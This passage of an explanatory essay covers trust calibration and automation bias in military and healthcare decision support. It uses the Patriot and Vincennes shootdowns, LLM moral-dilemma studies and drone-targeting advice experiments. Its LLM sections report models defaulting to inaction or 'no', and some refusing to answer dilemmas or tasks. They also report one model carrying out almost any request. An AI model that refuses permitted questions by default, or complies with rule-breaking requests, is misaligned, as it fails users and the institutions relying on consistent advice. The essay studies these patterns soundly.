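# Fallibility and trust calibration in AI moral decision-making in military and healthcare agencies

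## Over-trust, under-trust and what calibrated trust means

Armed forces use software to classify radar tracks and nominate targets. Hospitals use it to rank patients by urgency, and insurers use it to decide which care to pay for. Much of this software is decision support, meaning that it recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. Its output amounts to a moral judgement whenever it determines or influences a choice between people's lives, health, rights or claims, even if nobody built the system to reason about ethics. For example, a radar classifier that labels an airliner as a missile can cause the deaths of everyone aboard.

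All such systems make mistakes, and so do the people who check them, either by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. Researchers on trust calibration study how people can rely on a system only as far as its reliability warrants. The field is older than current AI, and two military accidents are still its standard examples. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are used to illustrate too much trust and the USS Vincennes accident of 1988 too little, though the official inquiries support a more complicated account of both.

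### The Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires interceptor missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. On 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

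Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. The contributing causes he listed included a failure of the aircraft's IFF equipment ("identification friend or foe", a transponder that answers coded challenges), very wide criteria in the Patriot software for identifying anti-radiation missiles, and weak rules of engagement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists crew training, firing doctrine and the battery's autonomous operation. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the IFF equipment had appeared to the Tornado's crew to work normally, so they probably had no warning that it had failed. Less is publicly known about the F/A-18 shootdown. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had mistaken the jet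 for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the military's published summary did not explain the misidentification.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the whole Patriot deployment and found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, a ratio that the Board put at 4,000 friendly to one enemy. At that ratio, even a very small error rate does great damage. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile and never missed a real one, about half of its missile alarms would be false. The same software therefore deserves far more trust during a heavy missile attack than when nearly everything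 in the sky is friendly.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the operators' own bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) repeats an account from a 2004 paper by the human-factors researcher Mary Cummings that the operators complied with the system although they had noticed that some displays were wrong. The Board's public summary contains no such finding, and the Board warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case, where the crew had fired within existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The inquiries do support the charge that the institution had built excessive trust into the training, the software and the rules before the operators used the system.

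### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with some 290 people on board. The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. But according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar and other sensor data, had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet. The aircraft's transponder replied only in Mode III, which any aircraft can use, and never in Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

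Aegis supplied altitude, speed and transponder codes, and people had to infer the rest. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever promised that Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". The official record therefore contradicts the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the output. One of the false clues came through the ship's equipment. An operator had left the range setting of his transponder interrogator on the airfield at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and the investigators thought that he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

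The altitude error was closer to a failure to use good data. One member of the watch team kept calling out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the readout on his own console, which would have shown a climb. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified about his colleagues. Navy medical experts suggested that the man who made the calls had become convinced he was watching an F-14 and then unconsciously distorted later data to fit that belief, an effect they called scenario fulfilment. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and the large screens in front of him could not display altitude in real time.

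The investigators thought that he might have held fire if he had relied only on the Aegis data. His superiors disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last one may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it would have settled anything, given the lack of time and the other signs of threat. The officers trusted each other's spoken reports and left the reliable Aegis figures unread, but nobody aboard is on record as having considered a recommendation from Aegis and rejected it.

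### A vocabulary for misplaced trust

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have classified such failures since the 1990s. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much), disuse (neglecting it when it would do better than manual work) and abuse (designers or managers automating a function without regard for the effect on the people who must work with it). The Defense Science Board's findings on Patriot fit abuse at least as well as misuse.

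Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because no alert came. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues produced the classic example of an error of commission in a flight simulator in 1992, when an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. A pilot makes an error of omission when the autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude, no alarm sounds, and the pilot does not check the altimeter. In the related problem of complacency, people who supervise automation detect its malfunctions less often than people who do the same job by hand.

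People can also trust a system too little, rejecting its advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. This is called algorithm aversion. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described it in people who saw an algorithm make mistakes and then relied on human judgement that was worse.

The standard account of calibrated trust comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described trust as an attitude that should match what the automation can do. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability in the case at hand. Lee and See also considered how finely trust discriminates. If a doctor's trust has good "resolution", it responds to real differences in capability. If it has good "specificity", the doctor can rely on a tool for chest X-rays while doubting it for wrists, or doubt it this week because the hospital has just changed scanners.

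Calibrated trust should lead to appropriate reliance, which means taking advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. But reliance does not always reflect trust. A clinician may distrust a tool and still obey it because the hospital penalises deviation. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers nonetheless measure the two in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the advice. Such a count can be very misleading. If a system is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a reviewer follows it in exactly 950, her reliance looks perfect, but all 50 of her rejections may have been of good advice.

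Measuring two rates avoids this problem. The catch rate is the share of a system's wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false override rate is the share of its right recommendations that she rejects. Both rates rise if she is suspicious of the system and fall if she defers to it. To raise the catch rate while keeping the false override rate low, she must be able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

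Institutions also need reasoned skepticism, a policy of not relying on an AI system until evidence supports doing so, and of stating in advance which evidence would raise or lower that reliance. It differs from plain distrust in that evidence can satisfy it.

### Whom to blame

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak and strong automation bias by how the user treats contrary evidence. In the weak form, the user never consults the available evidence, while in the strong form, the user knows of it but disregards it. A nurse would show weak bias by giving the dose on the screen without opening the patient's chart, and strong bias by reading in the chart that the patient's kidneys are failing and giving the dose anyway.

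The paper finds different faults in the two nurses. Weak bias is negligence because a person whose role demanded care exposed someone else to an avoidable risk. The nurse who read the chart was attentive enough. Her fault is deference, since she gave the system's verdict more weight than her own because it came from the system, and so gave up a judgement that her role obliged her to make. The paper does not condemn all deference, since following a system may be rational when it clearly outperforms people on a task they cannot check.

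Both charges apply only if the contrary evidence was accessible. The paper's test for this is demanding, since it requires that someone with the expertise proper to the role could have recognised the conflict with full effort. If the workload or the design of the display put the evidence out of practical reach, the error is not automation bias, and responsibility moves towards whoever set the workload or bought the display. The published record suggests that this is closer to what happened in the Tornado case, where the transponder was silent, the battery was operating autonomously, and the software's criteria were too wide. The adviser on the Vincennes had the correct altitude directly in front of him, so his lapse resembles weak bias, except that the cue he failed to check came from a colleague.

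Incentives can also lead people to follow a system they don't trust. NarxCare, an American program, scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors who prescribe against its recommendations may be flagged as overprescribers, which puts their reputation and possibly their licence at risk. A doctor who complies for that reason may not trust the score at all, and training against automation bias would not help her.

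A sceptic can object that strong automation bias hardly exists, because people who set their own judgement aside may lack confidence in it, and it is then sensible to defer to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that calibration depends on what the system can do, not on how the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is creditworthy. He knows that the scoring system's data underrepresent gig workers like this applicant, but he follows its high-risk label anyway. The answer works in his case because he has a specific reason to doubt the system. It is weaker for a user who knows only that she and the system disagree. If the system's record is better than hers, calibrated trust means following it, and doing so is not bias just because one outcome is bad.

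The best evidence they cite for the strong form comes from a 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants studied another player's record before deciding whether to cooperate. Of those who judged the other player very likely to defect, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect. The stakes were those of a laboratory game, but the AI-labelled advice led many participants to act against a judgment they had formed from the evidence.

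### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Machine-learning engineers also use the word "calibrated" to describe models. A model is statistically calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it gets about 80% right of all the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence. This can be true even if nobody looks at the stated confidence. Calibrated trust describes the user, so a clinician who has learned from experience that a model's "99%" means roughly 85% may have well-calibrated trust in the model even though the model itself is badly calibrated.

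Statistical calibration also holds on average over a population, while the user has to judge a single case. Suppose a triage model states 90% confidence for each of 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. It is calibrated overall, but it is right about 752 of the 800 adults (94%) and only 148 of the 200 children (74%). A doctor on the children's ward who gives the model 90% trust is trusting it too much, and she cannot tell this from the overall figure. Good calibration also does not guarantee that a model will help reviewers pick out doubtful cases. A model that states 95% confidence in every recommendation and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores do not show a reviewer which recommendations are more likely to be wrong.

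### Three places where the judgement can fail

Both kinds of calibration need a fact of the matter to check the output against, and moral judgements provide one only in part. For example, software that ranks patients for the last bed in intensive care can get the facts wrong, such as by overestimating one patient's chance of survival. It can also weigh values badly, perhaps by ranking on survival alone when need or waiting time should also count. And it can misapply sound facts and values to the case, as when it gives a high rank to a patient who has refused intensive care in writing.

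The Tornado shootdown involved all three. The software made an error of fact when it classified an aircraft as a missile. Its wide criteria also reflected a choice about values, because a wider definition of a missile lets fewer real missiles through but puts more friendly aircraft under fire. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been tighter and matched to the known Iraqi threat. Finally, the Army applied an operating philosophy designed for heavy missile attack to a campaign in which nearly everything in the air was friendly.

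Errors of fact can be checked, at least afterwards, when investigators find the wreckage or the patient's outcome is known. Errors of application can often be settled by reading the rule and the file together. There is no agreed way to check how values were weighed. Two doctors may accept every prediction about two patients and still disagree about who should have the bed, and no later observation will show which of them was right. Benk and Sokol make a related point about trust calibration in general. They argue that it presupposes an oracle that can determine whether an output was correct, and that it works for what decision theorists call small-world problems, whose options, states and consequences are all known. In large-world problems, the goals themselves are partly open. In their example, a hiker follows a correct recommendation to take the shorter path, finds no shelter from the storm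 there, slips and injures his head. They add that advice may change what the user wants, which also changes the standard for judging the advice.

An institution can still use indirect measures, though each has a known weakness. It can test consistency by changing details that should not matter, such as a patient's name or the order of the options, and checking whether the ranking changes. It can compare outputs with its own stated policy. It can also track the share of contested decisions that someone with authority changes on appeal. But a system can consistently apply a bad principle, and a policy can be unjust or too vague to test against. The dead and many of the very ill cannot appeal, and a reversal shows only that the second decision-maker disagreed with the first, not that the first was wrong.

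### When a reviewer helps

Armed forces and health agencies commonly guard against errors with a human in the loop, a person who must approve each action in advance. Whether that person reduces the number of errors can be calculated, provided that the facts or a stated policy define what counts as right and wrong.

If a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations to act, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong, a catch rate of 20% means she stops 10 of the wrong ones. A false override rate of 2% means she also blocks 19 of the right ones.

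| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful acts | 50 | 40 |
| Missed acts | 0 | 19 |
| Total errors | 50 | 59 |
| Total if a wrongful act counts ten times | 500 | 419 |

By simple count she has made matters worse, although she overrules only one good recommendation in fifty. The general condition follows directly. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, here the share of its recommendations to act that are right, *c* the catch rate and *r* the false override rate. Out of *N* recommendations, (1−*a*)*N* are wrong and the reviewer removes (1−*a*)*cN* errors; *aN* are right and she adds *a*·*rN* errors. Review lowers the total only if

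(1−*a*)*c* > *a*·*r*

In the example the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.019. The condition can be rearranged as *c*/*r* > *a*/(1−*a*), which means that the ratio of the catch rate to the false override rate must exceed the odds that a recommendation is right. Those odds are 4 to 1 for a system with 80% accuracy, 19 to 1 at 95% and 99 to 1 at 99%. This reviewer's ratio is 10, so she reduces errors if the system's accuracy is below about 91% and increases them if it is higher. Reviewers of a more accurate system therefore need to be more discriminating, but they may well be less so. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experimenters have tried to measure *c* and *r* in soldiers and clinicians.

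The calculation so far counts a wrongful act and a missed one equally. If a wrongful act is *w* times as bad, the condition becomes *w*(1−*a*)*c* > *a*·*r*. With *w* at 10, the 10 wrongful acts that the reviewer prevents count as 100, while the 19 missed acts that she adds still count as 19. Her veto now does more good than harm, as it does for any *w* above 1.9, with no change in her performance or the system's. If the recommended act is to give antibiotics for suspected sepsis, a missed act may be the worse error. In that case *w* is below 1, and the reviewer has to be more accurate than under equal weighting to justify her veto. Because *w* is a value judgment, testing cannot determine it. Someone in the institution has to choose it and should write it down; otherwise the agency cannot say whether its human review does good or harm.

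Equivalently, review helps when the share of overrides that were justified exceeds 1/(1+*w*). That threshold is one half if both errors count equally and about 9% if a wrongful act counts ten times as much. In the example, 10 of 29 overrides (34%) were justified, so review helps only under the second weighting. This form of the condition is easier to audit because a hospital or a command can estimate the share from its log of overrides, without finding every error that its reviewers let through.

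The arithmetic assumes that rejecting a recommendation leads to no action, and that taking no action was right whenever the recommendation was wrong. It leaves out the time that review takes, which on the Vincennes would have used up part of the less than four minutes available. It also covers only recommendations to act. A reviewer who sees only those recommendations cannot catch errors of omission, so her figures leave out the patients the system never flagged.

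## Language models tested on moral dilemmas

Whether human review helps depends on the system's accuracy, which is hard to measure for moral judgements because the correct answers are seldom known. Researchers who study large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, therefore mostly measure consistency. They count how often a model's recommendation changes between two versions of a dilemma that differ only in an irrelevant detail. If one course of action is right, a model that recommends it in one version and rejects it in the other has made a mistake, even if nobody can say which answer was wrong.

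### A preference for inaction and for "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) with human participants. In the first of four studies, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 22 problems. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as a household deciding whether to save water in a drought.

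In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. In the other nine problems, the models looked more altruistic than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. Much of their apparent altruism may therefore have been the same preference for inaction.

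In the second study, with 474 new participants, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people did not share. Suppose someone is on an important call when a roommate needs help. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call?" and "Do you stay on the call?" has advised both staying and leaving. The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the models. With a gap of that size, a hospital could get different advice from the same model depending on whether the question on its form is about giving a treatment or withholding it.

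The fourth study looked for the cause by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The version its developer had tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The untuned version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot tuning commonly rewards answers that people rate highly, and Maier told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect or prevent these biases.

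### The retest on newer models

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says so, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version but lets the friend kill it in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and answering "yes" both times as action bias. The table gives the results for six of the models.

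| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

These figures limit how accurate the models can be. If one outcome is right in each pair, every inconsistent pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so the error rate is at least half the share of inconsistent pairs. That minimum is about 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 13% for Grok 4.3. The true rates could be much higher, since a model can also choose the wrong outcome both times.

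Two things weaken the inference. First, Lee and colleagues selected hard cases, keeping only scenarios where a model favoured opposite outcomes when prompted to argue from five ethical theories. In a random sample from the whole pool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose inaction both times in only 8.3% of pairs. Second, some moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone who accepts that distinction can decline both to order the deer's death and to prevent it without contradiction, but the distinction does not justify answering "no" both to staying on a call and to leaving it.

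The retest also cannot separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, omission bias and a tendency to answer "no". Inaction is always the "no" answer in these pairs, so a model that merely tended to say "no" would produce the same pattern. Lee and colleagues also did not test people. The newer models still show a pattern that looks like omission bias, but the retest does not show whether they have more of it than people do, whether the separate tendency to say "no" persists, or whether chatbot tuning caused either.

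Changing the prompt helped only partly. Across eight mostly older models, the average rate of double inaction was 30% when the model had to answer at once, 21% when the prompt asked for a general moral principle first, and 14% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. But step-by-step reasoning also raised the rate of double action from 6% to 14%. Asking the model to argue against its first answer, a technique psychologists recommend to people, raised double inaction to 40%. A hospital that added such an instruction as a safeguard could make the bias worse.

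### Wording, context and date

Changes much smaller than reversing the default can alter a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' judgements, and concluded that earlier claims about those judgements did not hold.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found the same fragility when he repeated a 2025 study of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. When he named the problem in the prompt and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time and often gave no clear answer. When he described the scene and asked the same question, it answered "yes" every time. It also answered "yes" 99% of the time when asked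 whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, but an act can be permissible without being what one should do.

Himmelreich also tested two "reasoning" models, o3 and o3-mini, which generate intermediate steps before answering. Their answers were much steadier on the trolley problem, with between 86% and 100% "yes" in every version, but not on the footbridge problem, in which the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. On that problem, o3-mini answered "yes" 2% of the time when the prompt named the problem and 71% when the prompt described it, mainly because it refused to answer most of the time when the prompt named the problem.

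Himmelreich also found, by accident, that a model's answers can change from one date to another. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same prompt and model version. He suspects that OpenAI had changed a safety filter outside the model. A deployed system may therefore behave differently from the one an agency tested, even if the agency keeps the same model version. He tested only OpenAI models, none from later than 2025, and required yes-or-no answers.

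A model should respond to some changes in a case. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) averaged out the effects of wording and then added details that also affect people's judgments. They made the benefits of breaking a moral rule explicit, described the victim's suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to recommend breaking the rule. Most responded most strongly to the explicit benefits, which had the smallest effect in a survey of 132 people (8 points). The relative had the largest effect on people (12 points). Models that agreed with people on cases without these details did not necessarily change their judgments as people did when the details were added, so an agency that tests a model only on the simpler cases would miss this difference.

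Who narrates a dilemma can also affect a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, edited 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. In 37.9% of them, the verdict stayed the same after superficial edits but changed when the point of view changed. If the same holds for official files, a complaint in a patient's own words and a ward manager's neutral summary of it could lead to different recommendations.

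Agencies also have to decide cases on which reasonable people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched human judgements where people largely agreed but did worse where people were divided, relying on a narrower set of values than people did. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude refused tasks rather than lie, while xAI's Grok carried out almost anything a user asked. In one scenario, a doctor wants to bypass protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. A hospital's choice of model therefore partly determines how staff requests to break the rules are handled.

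### Why well-rated advice can be unreliable

Readers nonetheless rate this advice highly. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 participants judged the model's advice on 50 dilemmas more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but saw no significant difference in nuance. The article's title overstates the result, because the experiment measured readers' opinions of the advice and involved only one expert. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with some skepticism because the column's questions are so hard.

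GPT-4o was also among the models that Cheung and colleagues and Himmelreich tested, so the model that readers rated above an ethicist is one whose answers changed with the wording of the question. The two findings are compatible because a reader who sees one answer to one version of a dilemma can judge whether it is clear, kind and well argued, but cannot see that a slightly different question would have produced the opposite advice with equally good arguments. Readers would need to compare many answers to judge the model's reliability.

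Style probably accounts for part of the high ratings. In a 2024 experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 US adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of people. The human evaluations came from undergraduates, however, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to the models' writing style. If developers tune models towards answers that people like, high ratings partly reflect that tuning, which the Llama comparison suggests may also have introduced the bias. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with an ethicist using a 2026 model, but a model that writes better would probably do well even if its advice were no more reliable.

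### Distrusting the adviser and following the advice

In a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, participants read advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice was sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Participants' judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

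More recent evidence points the same way but comes from other kinds of question. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues used short conversations with a model to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Unlike a dispute about whose need should come first, however, a conspiracy theory can be refuted with facts. The trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which many participants followed AI-labelled advice against their own assessment, was closer to a moral choice. Cheung and colleagues measured only the advice, and Maier told Dolan that it is still an open question how far biases in the advice sway the people who receive it.

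People say they distrust artificial moral advisers. Simon Myers and Jim Everett found in 2025 that people trusted an artificial moral adviser less than a human one even when both gave identical advice. Even participants who agreed with the machine's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* links this distrust to the perception that machines cannot fully think or feel.

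These results are consistent if trust is distinguished from reliance. Readers who don't know the source may prefer the machine's text, readers who do know it may report less trust, and either group may still follow the advice. An agency therefore cannot infer from its staff's stated scepticism that they will catch bad moral advice. Distrust based on the machine label is also not calibrated, because it lowers trust in good and bad advice alike. If a model correctly flags that a ward has ignored a patient's written refusal of treatment, a nurse who dismisses the warning because it came from a machine makes an error called algorithm aversion.

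### Tests of moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, proposes that evaluators test models for moral competence as well as moral performance. Moral performance is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence is the ability to produce them because of the morally relevant considerations. The distinction matters most for cases that nobody has tested. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, gives the example of a model that allocates organ transplants. If the model ranks patients correctly for the wrong reason, it may fail on the first patient for whom the right reason would give a different ranking.

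The roadmap describes three obstacles. A model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data without reasoning itself, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations, so one correct verdict reveals little about which ones the model used. A model used around the world also serves people with incompatible moral views, so evaluators cannot simply adopt one community's answers as the standard. In response, the roadmap recommends both tests designed to expose imitation and tests designed to confirm competence.

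*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses several dimensions of moral competence, including whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case and how it weighs them. Standard dilemmas don't test whether a model can identify these features, because the writer has already left out the irrelevant details that fill pages of a real patient file.

Researchers often use another language model to grade the answers. In Philosophy Bench, for example, three models score them by majority vote. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) objects that using models as graders assumes they already have the competence being tested. It proposes checking instead whether a model picks out the same moral features when irrelevant details change. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) likewise proposes structural conditions that a model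 should meet before anyone decides which values it ought to have. Such tests can disqualify a model without agreement on the right moral answers, but they cannot show that passing models have good values.

### Whether an official may defer

Even if a model passed improved competence tests, philosophers would still disagree about whether a person should adopt its moral verdicts without seeing for herself why they are right. This debate about moral deference predates chatbots. In 2014 David Enoch defended deference, arguing that a person who knows that someone else judges moral questions more reliably, but follows her own opinion anyway, exposes others to a greater risk that she will wrong them. In his view, her wish to work things out for herself does not justify that risk. Alison Hills had argued in 2009 that acting well requires moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why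 an act is right and apply that explanation to similar cases. A person who does the right thing on someone else's advice may lack that understanding even if the advice is reliable.

An official may have to tell a patient that the last available kidney has gone to someone else on a model's recommendation. On Enoch's view, she can say that the model makes such decisions better than she does. This may be a good answer for the prediction of survival, which the hospital can check, and the patient would gain nothing if the official used her own worse estimates. It is a much weaker answer for the choice to give survival more weight than waiting time, because no outcome can show whether that choice is right.

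A program's moral accuracy score often measures only how well it agrees with its trainer. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, an early program called MedEthEx learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts on sample cases and could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. A score of 95% for such a program would mean that it agreed with its trainer 95% of the time. A patient could reasonably ask why that trainer's views should decide his case. The same question applies to models aligned to a chosen decision-maker's values. A system that predicts the patient's own wishes avoids this question only when no one else's interests are at stake.

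On Hills's view, the official must be able to give the reason herself, for instance that the other patient had waited two years longer. This helps the patient, who can then object if the file has his own waiting time wrong. But an official who acts only on reasons she grasps will sometimes reject a correct recommendation because she cannot follow it, and her sincerity does not help a patient who misses out on a kidney as a result. To understand the decision, she must be able to say what would have changed it, and reading out the model's explanation is not enough, since a model can produce a fluent explanation for either answer.

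Hills's requirement also seems too strong for public office. Officials apply laws and allocation rules that they did not write and may think mistaken, and most people would not want a transplant official to replace the rules with her own moral insight. This deference is acceptable partly because an accountable body adopted the rule in public and the patient can check whether the official applied it correctly. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats political legitimacy as a separate problem from justified belief. A model's good record helps justify believing its moral judgments, but it does not give the model authority over the patient.

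Enoch's argument does not yet support deferring to language models on how to weigh values either. It applies only when the official has good grounds to think the other judge is more reliable than she is, and nobody has shown that language models are more reliable than officials in hard cases. Even if someone did show this, she would still owe the patient the reason for the decision, because without it he could not tell whether the model had used the wrong waiting time.

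## Experiments on AI advice about military targets

Moral advice is hard to mark as right or wrong, but a simulated target is either an enemy or not, so experimenters can count the errors that advice about it causes. Since 2022, several groups have shown people simulated targets, given them advice supposedly from an AI, and recorded whether they followed it. In one pair of experiments, people usually changed their minds when a robot contradicted them, but in another, AI labels had no measurable effect on whom cadets shot. The participants were students, cadets or members of the public, and none used a real targeting system.

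### Random advice in a drone simulation

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people deliberately uninformative advice. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. A symbol on each image marked either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then agreed with them in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether their answer was correct. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, without being told whether they had been right.

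To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage left by a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid causing harm by never firing. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. In the second, 423 US adults did the task online with one of three robots: the same humanoid, a talking machine with cameras, or a version of that machine that gave its verdicts in a text box.

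| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of final answers when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer. When it disagreed, the online group's final accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, because first answers were right 65% of the time and switching made a right answer wrong. A participant who always switched would have been right in only 35% of those rounds. Accuracy over the whole task fell less, by roughly 9 points for the students and 12 for the online adults, because the robot disagreed in only half of the rounds.

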